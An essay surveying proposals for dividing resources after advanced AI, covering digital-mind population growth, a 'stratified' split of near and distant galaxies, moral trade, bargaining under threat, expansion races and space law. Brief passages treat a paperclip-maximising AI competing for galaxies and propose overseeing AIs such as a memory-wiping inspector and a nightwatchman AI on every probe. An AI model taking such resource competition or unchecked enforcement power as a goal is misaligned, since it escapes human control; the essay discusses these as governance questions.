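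Making each digital mind use less energy would help only briefly. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) suppose that the energy one human needs for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. Each mind would use 1/120 as much energy as a person. If the population of digital minds doubled every year, it would outgrow that advantage in about seven years.

Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 experts, whose median estimate was a 50% chance that digital minds will exist by 2050. The median forecast was that within five years of the first one's creation, digital minds could collectively have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans. Starting from a single mind with a human's capacity, the total would have to double every two months. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who consider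 digital minds likely or important, so the figures are better evidence of what specialists worry about than of what will happen.

### A limited claim with unlimited claimants

A digital mind might need very little to live well, and so be easier to satisfy than any human. But if anyone can create more such minds, each with an equal claim, the total has no upper limit. Shulman and Bostrom say this would make claims to public support "effectively insatiable".

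They use a basic income as an example. If digital minds have the same right to it as humans, an equal payment would eventually fall below what a human needs to survive. The state could instead try to give every recipient an equal benefit, but then most of the money would go to digital minds, because the sum that keeps a human alive for a day might sustain a digital mind for a year. Wages would not solve the problem, because owners could keep making workers until pay fell to the cost of running a machine. *Superintelligence 18*, from an online reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, quotes his description of the surviving humans as "idle rentiers". They have anti-aging medicine and virtual reality but are very poor, and live on savings or state subsidies.

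One solution is to fix shares by group, so that later copying can't dilute them. Shulman and Bostrom consider giving 99.99% of resources to digital minds extremely efficient at turning resources into well-being, and 0.01% to humans. Someone who wants the greatest total welfare would get 99.99% of what she wants. Ordinary humans might get more than 90% of what they want, because 0.01% of an astronomical total is still an enormous amount. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively suggest that each person should have at least a quadrillionth of the accessible universe. For eight billion people, that minimum comes to 0.0008% of the total.

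Universal benefit has a similar advantage, because no one can be added to the group of people alive at the transition. But a digital mind created a year later may be as capable of suffering as anyone in that group. Shulman and Bostrom also note that a good split is easier to describe than to maintain, since digital minds with equal votes would be an enormous majority and could rewrite the property laws.

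### Can a thin framework limit reproduction?

Bostrom and colleagues argue that a society must either impose conditions on creating new minds or risk having vast numbers of them who get only what they need to work and whose owners terminate them when they no longer cover their costs. They prefer the conditions, and call a right to unlimited reproduction "hardly defensible" where Malthusian pressures are strong.

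Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn suggest a fairly thin rule about who may have offspring, although reproduction seems to belong to the part of life that a thin framework leaves alone. Anyone who wants to create a mind must first set aside enough wealth to give it an adequate life without further transfers. The rule doesn't depend on any judgment about which minds are worth creating or what they should believe. Like a rule against theft, it protects other people's resources, in this case by stopping anyone from creating dependants whom everyone else would have to support.

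Suppose everyone has a thousand times today's average wealth, and anyone who copies themselves must give each copy ten times today's average. A person could then multiply at most a hundredfold before running out of money, and people who made no copies would keep their wealth. But the rule doesn't protect people who own little and live on wages, since a copy with an endowment can still take their jobs. To protect them, the rule would have to come with a share of capital for everyone.

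Requiring an endowment for each new copy wouldn't protect elections either, because a wealthy faction could pay for enough copies to form a majority. A democracy would then have to deny some persons an equal vote, restrict the creation of voters, or let those who can pay for more copies have more political power. One proposal is to split the original's vote among its copies, so that making more copies wouldn't add votes. This would treat some persons as less than full citizens, which many people would find harder to accept than the endowment requirement.

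Shulman and Bostrom test such rules by asking whether humans would accept them for themselves. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a reactor, they would probably require parents to post a bond or get a permit under a quota. The test supports the bond better than the quota, because somebody has to decide who gets the permits, and groups with opposed values would fight over that decision.

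Hanson objects to strong limits of any kind. In *Don't Enslave Digital Minds*, he argues that the dominant world culture is drifting into dysfunction because selection no longer corrects it, and that competition among freely multiplying digital minds would restore selection pressure. He thinks tightly controlling such minds so that they serve humans looks much like slavery. Millidge (2025), in *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, partly supports him, arguing that harsh competition need not wipe out variety or cooperation. Plankton compete fiercely, yet no single species has replaced the rest. But Millidge's point is about which values would survive, and plankton still live at subsistence. If Hanson is right, many people should give up abundance for the sake of a healthier culture, and a settlement that promised them abundance would have to override his objection.

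Enforcement is the larger difficulty. Anyone with enough hardware could create minds in secret, so Bostrom and Shulman think society would need to monitor even privately owned computers. They suggest an AI inspector that reports crimes and then discards its memory of everything else. This might protect privacy, but groups that distrust one another would all have to trust the inspector. The rule would also have to apply almost everywhere, because a country that opted out could soon have more minds than the rest of the world combined. And it would have to come early, because once billions of unendowed minds exist, someone must either pay for them or switch them off.

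## A proposal to give different galaxies to different values

Epsilon-magnanimity helps people whose wants take few resources to meet, but it does little for people with linear values. *Stratified Utopia*, an essay published online in 2025, proposes giving people with linear values almost the whole universe, because few other people want it.

### Nearby and distant resources

The essay sorts values into two clusters, "mundane" and "exotic", and suggests that most people hold some of each. Mundane values include raising children, going to parties and being admired by friends. A modest amount of resources satisfies them, they mostly concern the near future, and they involve real places and bodies, so a simulation wouldn't satisfy them. Exotic values are linear in resources. Someone who wants to maximise total happiness, for example, cares as much about happiness a trillion years from now as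 next year, and doesn't mind if the happy beings are computer programs.

People with everyday values therefore need the solar system, or perhaps the local cluster of galaxies, while people with expansive values can wait billions of years for a spaceship to reach somewhere much further away. This happy coincidence, as the author calls it, means each side could get about 99% of what it wants.

The author pictures space as a series of shells around the Earth of 2025. The innermost, Level 0, is today's world without atrocities such as factory farming and extreme poverty. People there still drive to school and hold ordinary jobs. The shells further out have better government, then lives lasting centuries, material plenty, redesigned bodies and, at Level 6, virtual worlds. Level 7 has minds that pursue science or freedom but aren't human in any meaningful sense. Level 8 may contain only beings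 in the best possible state of welfare. At Level 9, matter takes whatever form the most refined version of our values would favour, possibly with nobody there to experience it. The author asks readers not to take these descriptions too seriously. When a commenter asked whether people who wanted to live forever would have to leave Earth, the reply was that they might, unless their neighbours didn't mind living beside immortal robots.

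One could instead divide time, giving the first million years to everyday values and everything afterwards to expansive ones. The author rejects this because many people with ordinary wants still care about their distant descendants, who would lose their claim when the million years ended. Every sacred site would also eventually pass to people with expansive values.

### From 50% to 99%

This example is simplified from a footnote in the essay. One side puts 99% of its value on nearby resources and 1% on distant ones, and the other side does the reverse. If they split everything equally, each gets 50% of what it wants. If they trade so that the first side has everything nearby and the second has everything distant, each gets 99%.

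The gain comes entirely from the two sides' different priorities. If each side put only 60% of its value on its favourite resources, swapping would raise both from 50% to 60%, and if they had the same priorities it would achieve nothing. Unlike in Drexler's model, abundance helps here mainly because technology makes distant galaxies reachable, which gives the two sides something to trade. A larger stock of the same goods wouldn't help much.

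The author thinks several different processes would lead to this division. In a market, people with everyday values would trade their claims to distant galaxies for guarantees about Earth. In negotiations, two standard theories of bargaining predict the same division. The Nash solution picks the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution equalises their gains as a proportion of the most each could hope for. An autocrat who held both kinds of values would divide the universe this way to satisfy both. A very powerful AI tasked with carrying out what humanity would want after long reflection might do the same.

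Surprisingly, the list includes war. The author argues that fighting uses up resources, so each side would exhaust its forces on the places it cared about most. One commenter expected any real war over values to end with the winner taking everything and making its control permanent. That seems more likely if one side is much stronger. Armies divide territory when neither can destroy the other, but a side that had already won would not need to leave its enemy a home galaxy.

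Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, has a simpler version of the division. Suppose most people have fairly common-sense moral views, and a smaller group are total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of well-being. The majority could turn the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia while the utilitarians took all the other reachable galaxies. Both groups would get a future close to the best they could imagine, even if the utilitarians were a small minority.

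Extending the illustration shows how a minority might manage this. If the expansive side starts with only a tenth of everything, nearby and distant, it has 10% of what it wants and the everyday side has 90%. A full swap would raise both to 99%. In a competitive market with many owners on each side, the full swap would happen if the minority began with more than about 1% of the total. A minority with 0.1% could still buy a tenth of the distant galaxies, because the everyday side values them so little.

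But if the majority negotiated as a single bloc, it could hold out for much better terms. The minority with a tenth of everything would gain from giving up its nearby resources for anything above roughly 0.1% of the distant ones. Any deal between that and the full swap would benefit both sides, so the minority would get its 99% only if sellers competed with each other or the majority didn't push for the best terms it could get.

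### Moral trade

This kind of exchange is a moral trade. Ord (2015) introduced the term in *Moral Trade* for trades that are possible because the parties have different moral views. In one of his examples, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares mainly about animal suffering, while her friend Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty but eats meat because it is convenient. They agree that Paul will stop eating meat if Victoria gives 1% of her income to the poor. Each makes a small sacrifice and gets a world that is better by their own standards.

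People can trade even when they disagree completely about an issue. In another of Ord's examples, Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a charity for gun rights and Christopher is about to give $1,000 to one for gun control. Since the gifts would roughly cancel out, they send both to Oxfam instead. The deal can still make sense to both of them if they disagree somewhat about the facts. Suppose each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other's. Each would then expect the two original gifts, taken together, to help their cause as much as $500 given to their own side alone. Because Oxfam would get $2,000, they should still agree as long as each thinks a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own campaign.

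Ord thinks the main obstacle is trust, which he divides into two kinds. Factual trust is confidence that the other party is keeping the bargain, such as Victoria's belief that Paul isn't eating bacon at work. Counterfactual trust is confidence that the other party wouldn't have done the same thing anyway. Receipts, deposits and penalties help with factual trust, but no contract can prove that Paul would have kept eating meat without the bargain.

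Forethought expects superintelligent AI to help by making contracts "iron-clad", finding unnoticed deals and making them easier to arrange. That would mostly solve the problem of factual trust. The counterfactual problem is awkward for galaxies, because the everyday side would be selling something it had no plans to use. Ord warns that someone who sees nothing wrong with eating meat might start doing so in the hope that others will pay him to stop. Similarly, people with no interest in distant galaxies would have a reason to claim as many as they could before the negotiations started.

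There is some evidence on whether people would accept moral trades. Pelc (2025), in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, offered about 4,300 Americans hypothetical deals much like Rebecca and Christopher's. In the first of two surveys, respondents imagined that they had $100 for a political cause and met someone with $100 for the opposite cause. Both could instead give their money to a charity the respondent liked, such as a children's hospital. 86% accepted when the donations were for Democratic and Republican causes, and 73% accepted when they were for opposite sides of the abortion debate.

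Pelc tried to make the deal less attractive in the second survey. He ran it in the last days of the 2024 presidential campaign, included only Democrats and Republicans, and replaced the charity with public park conservation. Even so, 83% accepted. Strong partisans were less willing than moderates (78% versus 88%), which matters because strong partisans are the most likely to donate.

Respondents to the first survey named their main worry, and the most common specific answer was that the other person might cheat. Only 4% of those offered the party-political deal said it would betray their beliefs, compared with 12% of those offered the abortion deal. Pelc also told some respondents how members of Congress trade votes, expecting this to make moral trade seem normal, but it made them less willing to trade.

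These results are encouraging, but agreeing to redirect an imaginary $100 costs nothing, and a children's hospital is easy to like. The only attempt at a real market for such deals that both Ord and Pelc describe, a website called Repledge, closed before the 2012 election without matching any donations. Ord presumed it closed because of legal doubts, while Pelc blames a lack of money. It is also unclear whether trading makes opponents like each other more. In Pelc's early draft, the effect on hostility was too small to be statistically significant, although Pelc writes in a revised abstract of the study, *Moral Trade Under Polarization*, that trading may itself foster political tolerance.

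### Goods that serve two value systems

A swap requires two sides that want different resources. When they want the same resources, they may still find a use that suits both, which Forethought calls a "hybrid good". Suppose one group thinks only bliss matters and another cares mainly about wisdom. They could divide a galaxy equally and each run half as they like, or they could fill the whole galaxy with beings who are both very blissful and wise. If those beings were, say, 80% as blissful and 80% as wise as possible, each group would get 80% of what it wanted from the galaxy instead of 50%.

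Hybrid goods are easiest to find when the two aims don't interfere. Forethought gives the example of Annie and Bob, who both care about worship but follow different gods, and Claudia, who cares about the environment. Annie has more to gain from a deal with Claudia than from one with Bob, even though she and Bob seem to have more in common. A forest can contain a temple, but no act of worship in the example honours both gods. Similarity of values is therefore a poor guide to whether two groups can reach a settlement, and some of the hardest cases may be between groups with closely related religions or ideologies.

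Hybrid goods also become scarcer as groups get better at pursuing exactly what they want. If one very particular kind of mind produces bliss most efficiently and another produces wisdom most efficiently, a being that combines them may produce both poorly. Forethought thinks this would often happen when two groups have linear values.

### Four premises and a 5% chance

The author of *Stratified Utopia* considers the outcome desirable but unlikely. The estimate rests on four premises, each with a rough probability:

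- Whoever cares most about a resource gets it (75%).
- Everyday and expansive values have comparable influence when the division takes place (50%).
- At that point, the two kinds of values still call for different resources (45%).
- The division lasts (30%).

Multiplying these estimates gives about 5%. The author calls the calculation naive and says the figures could easily change. One commenter complained that the essay started from an attractive future and worked backwards to arguments for it. The author agreed, and put the chance at perhaps 5% to 10%.

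The first three premises together have a probability of about 17%, so on these figures such a division is more than three times as likely to happen as to last. Multiplying the figures is correct only if each one is the probability of its premise given that the earlier premises hold. Some events would make several premises true together. For instance, a binding agreement soon after space travel becomes practical would come before people's values changed and would make the result hard to undo.

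The author defends the second premise by arguing that people with expansive values are a minority, but have more than their share of wealth and of influence over AI. If one set of values dominated completely, there would be no division. The author adds that an AI that wanted to turn the universe into paperclips would also compete for distant galaxies, making them harder to obtain. Alien civilisations might also limit humanity to between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and the author fears this could be too few even for everyday values. That fear seems misplaced, since the author also says those values need very little.

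### Would everyday values stay small?

The third premise matters most for abundance, because the same AI that makes people rich may also change what they want. The author lists several ways this could happen. People might tell their AI systems to make as much money as possible, and the systems would then compete for galaxies on behalf of owners who had never wanted one. Or people might talk to AIs about physics and philosophy until the here and now no longer seemed special to them. They might grow fond of the AIs and begin to care about minds that can live anywhere. Over a long enough period, competition could also favour people who plan far ahead, leaving few others by the time anyone divided the universe.

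Forethought adds that wealth alone could have this effect. As people become richer, they satisfy the wants that are easy to satisfy and spend what remains on wants that aren't. These need not be altruistic, since someone might want a thousand blissful copies of himself, and then two thousand. Forethought concludes that the timing of a bargain could matter a great deal. If people negotiated now, many would be content with enough to meet their everyday needs. If they waited until they were very rich, only the linear part of their preferences would be left to bargain over, and satisfying it would take a lot of resources.

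This is a serious problem for the abundance argument. Greater wealth would make agreement easier only until people have what they need. After that, it might lead new rivals to compete for the stars.

*Stratified Utopia* replies that some attachments cannot expand. A Muslim who cares about Mecca has no use for a second Mecca in another galaxy. People may also refuse reflection that would change them. A parent, for example, might refuse to study philosophy if it could make her care less about her children. Forethought worries about expansion, but it partly supports this reply, because it suspects that most people today would either see no point in such reflection or regard the person they would become as alien. *Stratified Utopia* adds that its author, who likes weekend parties, feels no excitement at the thought of a universe ten times larger, but it admits that people cannot reliably predict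 how they would act if offered a galaxy.

### Objections to what happens far away

The swap in the illustration assumes that neither side minds what the other does with its share. Pelc describes two colleagues, one Jewish and one Christian, who exchange shifts so that each can keep their holy days. He considers this a convenient arrangement rather than a moral trade, because neither cares what the other does on a Saturday. Dividing the galaxies would be about as easy if everyday values were like this, but many people's moral views apply everywhere.

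A commenter said the essay's main gap was how to handle people who would consider each other's utopias worse than nothing. Some people think wild nature is full of horrible suffering, and others think life in an environment run entirely by AI would be torture. The author replied that people who worry most about suffering in nature usually care about the total amount of it, so they have much more at stake in distant galaxies than on Earth. The author had no good answer for somebody who cared only about ending all suffering on Earth, but thought such people were rare. The commenter objected that this was the most interesting question and that the author had given little evidence on it.

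The reply also doesn't address objections that people on Earth might have to what happens in the outer shells, where a majority of them could find fields of drugged, blissful shrimp repulsive. How much dislike it would take to stop the deal depends on how much each side owns at the start. In the illustration, an everyday side that owns half of everything gains 49 points from swapping, so it would refuse only if it hated the other side's plans almost as much as it loved everything it wanted. If it owns 90%, it gains only nine points, and a dislike about a tenth as strong would be enough. A powerful majority is therefore the hardest to persuade. It may not need to bargain at all, since Forethought points out that majority rule would let it ban things that it cares little about but a minority values highly.

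The essay proposes "firewalls" that would stop information from the outer shells reaching the inner ones, to keep ordinary life meaningful and prevent distant beings from interfering with it. Firewalls might spare later generations some distress, but the people who sign the agreement would know what they were agreeing to. A person who thinks it wrong to create certain beings still thinks it wrong when she can't see them. People behind a firewall also couldn't check whether the other side was keeping its promises.

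### Is 99% of the stars a fair share?

The author is somewhat uncomfortable with one set of values taking 99% of the stars, but argues that stars are a poor measure of fairness. Economists once tried to measure value by quantities of gold, land or labour, and the author thinks they did better when they looked at what people wanted. A "stellar theory of value" would repeat the earlier mistake. The proposal also satisfies what the author calls the Nothing-To-Mourn Principle, that nobody should look at the best future and grieve for something lost. Replacing Earth with efficient happiness machines would violate that principle.

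This is convincing for people who don't want the stars. It is less convincing for their descendants, who might later want them and find that their ancestors had sold them. The principle also fails in some cases on Earth, where more galaxies would help neither side. The author concedes that some people would mourn if nobody ever rebuilt the Jewish Temple in Jerusalem, while others would mourn if the al-Aqsa Mosque were destroyed to make room for it.

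### Keeping the division

The author understandably gives the last premise the lowest probability. People who make a contract cannot be sure that anyone will enforce it in a million years. The side with the distant galaxies would also eventually have vastly more resources than the side with one galaxy. If that side later decided it wanted Earth, Earth's safety would depend on how hard it was to attack.

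Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* suggests that the initial division may be very hard to change. If star systems are much easier to defend than to capture, whoever holds them at the start could keep them indefinitely. This would protect a bad division as well as a good one, so anyone who left the first negotiations with too little might never be able to get more.

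The expansive side would also have little reason to attack. In the illustration, taking the nearby resources would raise it from 99% to 100% of what it wanted. If it would lose everything in a failed attack, a 1% chance of failure would be enough to deter it. If it would lose only a tenth of its galaxies, the chance of failure would have to be about 9%. A total utilitarian has even less to gain, since the Milky Way is one galaxy among a great many. These thresholds are much lower than the 44% that deters a party with linear values in Drexler's model, because here each side already has nearly everything it wants. But an attack that risked almost nothing would still be worth making, and a side with millions of galaxies could probably mount one.

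Shulman and Bostrom suggest a different safeguard for their own split between humans and digital minds: creating a large majority of digital minds who want to uphold it. These minds would live well and would design their successors to share this commitment. Shulman and Bostrom are unsure whether it is right to design a mind so that it will consent. They point out that many people accept parents trying to teach their children particular loyalties, but would object to parents using genetic engineering to instill them.

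## Values that want every galaxy

In *Stratified Utopia*, people with linear values form one side of a bargain and receive nearly all the distant galaxies. In practice they could form many sides. A total utilitarian would want to fill a galaxy with happy minds, while an emperor would want to fill the same one with statues of himself. Neither cares much about Earth, so neither could persuade the other to give up the galaxy by offering Earth in exchange.

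A utilitarian's values are linear because she thinks twice as many happy lives are twice as good. Forethought points out that selfish values can also be linear. Someone might want ever more copies of himself, think 2,000 years of bliss twice as good as 1,000, or want to own galaxies as collector's items.

Few people want such things today, but the very common wish to stay alive might turn out to be linear. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, a forum essay about dividing up space, argues that people soon tire of bigger mansions but may not tire of living. With good enough technology, the length of a person's life would depend mainly on how much energy they had left, so a thousand galaxies would sustain them for roughly a thousand times as many years as one. Many people would not think the longer life a thousand times as good, since the shorter one would already be extremely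 long. But anyone who valued the last century of such a life as much as the first would have linear values.

### Two sides that want the same stars

Suppose the utilitarian and the emperor have to divide 20 billion galaxies. Both would gain from reaching more, because half of 40 billion is twice as good for each as half of 20 billion. But once the total is fixed, however large it is, every galaxy that goes to one is a complete loss to the other. This is why the break-even risk for linear values in Drexler's model never falls below 44%.

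Trade does little for groups with linear values, because hybrid goods are scarce between them even when they nearly agree. Forethought observes that two utilitarians who both believe pleasure is the only good still have to settle which experiences are best and what kinds of brain or machine produce them most efficiently. If one favours vast numbers of simple minds and the other favours a few enormous ones, each will regard the other's galaxies as mostly wasted. If each thinks the other's design achieves 5% of what is possible, an equal split gives both 52.5% of what they want, and a compromise design would probably not beat that.

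Some of today's moral agreement may also be temporary. Health, wealth and freedom are useful for almost any purpose, so people with very different ultimate aims can support the same policies. Forethought expects this agreement to break down once people have as much of these things as they can use and turn to their ultimate aims. It compares moral views to walkers who set out from the same spot. They are close together after ten metres whichever way they go, but may be very far apart after a hundred miles. Abundance would make people run out of shared projects sooner.

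### Where the extra money goes

Forethought's MacAskill and Moorhouse think that as people get richer, their spending will shift to the wants that fade most slowly, but that those wants may have nothing to do with doing good. They are responding to the hopeful argument that if selfish wants fade quickly and the wish to do good fades slowly or not at all, a person with even a weak wish to do good would spend almost everything on it once she became rich enough.

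A woman who earns $100,000 a year might have logarithmic utility for ordinary consumption and a weak linear preference for owning galaxies (the figures here are illustrative, not Forethought's). She would spend nothing on galaxies until her consumption reached $1 million a year, so nobody today would guess that she had this preference. If her income rose a thousandfold, to $100 million, she would spend $1 million on herself and $99 million on galaxies, even though her preferences hadn't changed.

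As a result, growth makes her less inclined to grab until she has most of what she needs, and more inclined after that. Her utility is 10 ln c + x, where c is what she consumes and x is what she spends on galaxies, both in units of her present income. If she faces the same choice between grabbing and sharing as the parties in Drexler's model, her break-even risk falls from 59% when resources grow by half to 24% when they grow sevenfold, then rises to 41% at a hundredfold and 44% at a thousandfold.

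The turning point depends on how strong the linear wish is. If it began to dominate her choices only at ten thousand times her present income, a thousandfold gain would leave her break-even risk at 8%, the same as for someone with purely logarithmic utility. Anyone arguing that abundance helps therefore has to estimate how rich people must be before their linear wishes dominate their choices.

Forethought tentatively concludes from current giving that far greater wealth would not make people spend a much larger share on others. By its figures, billionaires own about $16 trillion. At a real return of 5%, they could spend $800 billion a year without touching their capital, but they give away about $50 billion, or roughly 6% of that income. Forethought also finds very little correlation today between how rich people are and the proportion they give, and thinks the correlation may even be negative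 within rich countries. The $16 trillion figure is probably out of date, since Phenomenal World's *Orbital Enclosure* (2026) reports that SpaceX's flotation in June 2026 made Elon Musk the first dollar trillionaire.

The 6% is good evidence that wealth doesn't automatically produce generosity, but weaker evidence of what billionaires want instead. They can hardly be spending the other $750 billion a year on themselves, so much of it presumably stays in the companies they own. That would fit a desire for control that never fades, but it would also fit a plan to leave the fortune to charity, which annual figures would miss. People who become billionaires are also mostly those who kept accumulating when others would have stopped, so they are a poor guide to how other people would behave with the same money.

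### Would they fight?

A party with linear values is indifferent between a guaranteed half of everything and a coin toss for the whole, so any damage from fighting should make it prefer to share.

Suppose A would win a war against B with probability q, and the war would destroy a fraction d of the resources. Fighting is worth q(1 − d) to A and (1 − q)(1 − d) to B. These add up to 1 − d, so a peaceful division can give each side what it expects from fighting and still leave d to share. If the two sides are equally strong and war would destroy a tenth of the resources, each expects 45% from fighting but would get 50% from an equal split.

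This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks linear values make war inevitable. But the stronger side gets better terms. If A has a 90% chance of winning, it can hold out for at least 81%, and B cannot credibly refuse any offer above 9%. Overconfidence can also rule out a deal. If each side thinks it has a 60% chance of victory, each expects 54% from fighting, and no division can give both that much. These calculations don't depend on the total amount of resources, so abundance by itself makes such a deal neither easier nor harder.

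A majority might instead restrain people with linear values while there are still few of them, though they may not stay few. Forethought notes that people who care as much about the distant future as about the present have reason to save more, and so to own a growing share of the world. If a group with 1% of all wealth grows it by 5% a year while everyone else manages 3%, the group owns half after about 240 years, which leaves plenty of time to react. There might not be enough time at the growth rates that some forecasters expect from AI. If the group's wealth grows by 30% a year and everyone else's by 20%, the group owns half after about 57 years.

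Ordinary people, like the woman in the illustration, may also join them as they get richer. Forethought guesses that by the time of the bargaining, altruists will be about ten times as common among people with roughly linear preferences as in the general population. If so, about a tenth of the population would have such preferences. A framework that singled out a tenth of its members for what they wanted would hardly be thin. A cap on what anyone may own would treat everybody alike, but it would also block the trades in which people with everyday values sell distant galaxies they don't want.

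### Bargaining under threat

People who can gain from trade can often gain from threats too. In Forethought's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice could threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob hands over resources. If he complies, he has fewer resources for the things he values. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, the animals suffer. In both cases, unlike in most trades, Bob would prefer a world in which Alice had never existed.

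A few executed threats could outweigh the gains from a lot of trade, because on many moral views bad things matter more than good ones. Suppose Bob thinks a galaxy full of torture is a hundred times as bad as a galaxy full of happiness is good. If people carry out threats by filling 1% of all galaxies with torture, he will consider the result worse than an empty universe, even if the other 99% are full of happiness. Threats can do harm even if nobody carries them out, because scrupulous people are less willing to make them and so lose resources to people who do.

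Abundance could make the problem of threats worse, because someone who would never give up a tenth of her income to build a credible threat might willingly give up a millionth of a galaxy to build one.

Forethought is not sure that a legal system able to prevent such extortion would be stable or acceptable to everyone. One difficulty is the problem of counterfactual trust that Ord described. A farmer who builds a factory farm to extort money for closing it looks just like one who would have run it anyway. Researchers have published little on the problem, partly because they fear that publicity would make threats more likely. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they have not studied it closely. They leave open whether such threats can be prevented, although their optimism about moral trade depends heavily on the answer.

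### Expansion for its own sake

The utilitarian and the emperor both want galaxies to use. If they raced to claim as many as possible, they might burn whole stars to make their probes slightly faster. Both would end up with less, so they would have good reason to agree on a speed limit for probes.

Parties with certain values would gain nothing from such a limit. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) describes "locust" value systems, whose holders want only to acquire and consume resources. Such a party might burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one a little sooner, which would be senseless for anyone who had a use for the first. Nobody could bargain it into slowing down, because it wants to expand fast. Hardly any humans have this goal, but if the fastest expanders win the most territory, a few parties that do could end up with most of the universe. Forethought adds that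 nobody knows whether a star can be harvested quickly enough for the waste to matter.

One reply is that fast expanders could take only unoccupied territory. In an essay, Millidge (2025), an AI researcher who notes he is not a physicist, imagines an attack on the Milky Way from Andromeda, 2.5 million light years away. He assumes both sides have reached the limits of technology and can use all the energy in their galaxies.

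The attackers could focus the light of many stars into a beam that would destroy the Earth in microseconds. But they would see their targets as they were 2.5 million years ago, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. It would hit stars and planets, whose paths are predictable, but miss habitats that changed course at random. Projectiles at nine-tenths of the speed of light could steer towards moving targets, but the defenders could have up to 250,000 years of warning and would only have to nudge them off course. Invasion ships would have to brake, and the defenders would see their exhaust thousands of years before they arrived.

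Millidge concludes that an attacker would use up more resources than it could win. Even an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would end up with more of them by not attacking. This removes much of the fear that agents with linear values will fight forever, because the argument applies even to agents that always want more.

The conclusion is weaker over short distances. Millidge thinks defenders have only a slight advantage when neighbouring solar systems fight or when rival factions share a galaxy, and a young civilisation gathered around a few planets would be easy to destroy. He also assumes that attackers care how many resources they use. A civilisation that hated its neighbour, or enjoyed using up resources, could keep up a bombardment indefinitely. Even in peacetime, defenders must scatter their people and machines over billions of moving habitats to stay safe, which wastes energy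 and slows communication.

Strong defence also makes rivals race for empty galaxies instead of fighting over occupied ones. Wiblin, who retells Millidge's analysis for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, thinks that a few million years of settling galaxies, a short time by cosmic standards, would probably decide who owned nearly everything afterwards.

The nightwatchman proposal is meant to govern that race. Every probe that leaves the solar system would carry a superintelligent AI powerful enough to overrule the colony the probe founds. The AI would stop colonists from seizing other people's resources, destroying the universe or creating suffering on an enormous scale. It would let no further probe leave without a copy of itself, and it could enforce a limit on racing. Otherwise the colonists would govern themselves. This is a thin framework with a built-in enforcer, and it regulates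 what fast expanders do instead of what they value.

Enforcement has to be built in because punishment from a distance would come too late. Forethought imagines that Earl, on Earth, agrees to run blissful minds for Andy, in Andromeda, and Andy agrees to run copies of Earl in return. If Andy cheats, Earl could keep his side of the bargain for two million years before finding out. A local nightwatchman could check on Andy from the start.

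Forethought's proposal has serious dangers. A bad rule could become permanent, a single flaw could affect every colony, and the nightwatchman would probably have to monitor every large factory in each star system. Forethought itself would probably oppose it unless designers could guarantee that the AI would enforce only the short list of rules.

### How much is within reach

The expansion of the universe is carrying most galaxies away too fast for any probe to catch them. By a common rough estimate, the part still within reach contains as much matter as 20 billion Milky Ways, or two and a half for each person now alive. Slower probes would reach far fewer galaxies.

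Whether anyone could get there is much less certain. Epoch AI cites an analysis by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, who combined a probe design from the 1980s with a method for taking planets apart. They argued that within decades humanity could launch a project to colonise the whole reachable universe, but they made no explicit assumptions about AI workers. Even if AI raised world output a hundredfold, we still wouldn't know whether people had spread to the stars. Epoch AI wants researchers to take one technology at a time, such as a self-copying interstellar probe, and estimate how long a stated number of AI workers with stated abilities would need to build it.

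Somebody could gain a lasting lead without leaving the solar system. *How to make the future better*, another essay from Forethought, warns that one country or company could seize unclaimed resources near the Sun and turn a temporary technical advantage into permanent superiority. It suggests that this might increase the energy available to them a billionfold. The winner could then also launch the first probes. *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a forum post, says there is a high chance that whoever first builds a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun will gain decisive power, unless the race to build AGI has already determined who holds it.

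### The law on claims in space

Article II of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from appropriating outer space, the Moon or any other celestial body by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. The Moon Agreement of 1979 went further and made the Moon's natural resources the common heritage of mankind, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it.

More recent rules allow private gain. A 2015 US law lets American citizens own what they extract from asteroids and other celestial bodies, but disclaims sovereignty over the bodies themselves. The United States and seven other countries signed the Artemis Accords in 2020, and dozens more have joined since. The accords likewise hold that extraction is not in itself national appropriation. *Star Wars* (2025), from the left-wing think tank Common Wealth, describes wealthy countries and corporations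 as trying to privatise one of humanity's few remaining commons.

The distinction between owning ore and owning an asteroid works well enough for a small mine, but it would mean little if a company's robots could take apart the whole asteroid, or the planet Mercury, because nothing would be left for anyone else to use. None of these instruments allots galaxies, and the treaty has no enforcement body that could stop a probe.

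MacAskill's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* suggests two ways to prepare. Countries could agree on a reading of the treaty that makes "seizers keepers" grabs clearly illegal. Or, if they expect the present regime to collapse once space becomes valuable enough, they could design its replacement in advance. MacAskill also wants any major new institution to be temporary unless its members renew it. His model is Intelsat, the international satellite network, which began under interim agreements that helped to bring other countries in. This is a sensible precaution against lock-in, but letting an agreement expire wouldn't bring back probes that had already been launched.

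### A share for everyone

The fullest recent plan is in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Each person then receives a share of space that they can sell, subject to rules against slavery and torture. The project kept this part out of the main text. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the scenario, says the team worried that auctioning galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington.

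Selling shares would let people with everyday values trade galaxies for things on Earth, much like the division by location in *Stratified Utopia*. It would also concentrate the galaxies among people with linear values, who would bid against one another for each one. A commenter on *AI 2040* doubted that the market could work at this scale, because all the money on Earth might buy only a small minority of the shares.

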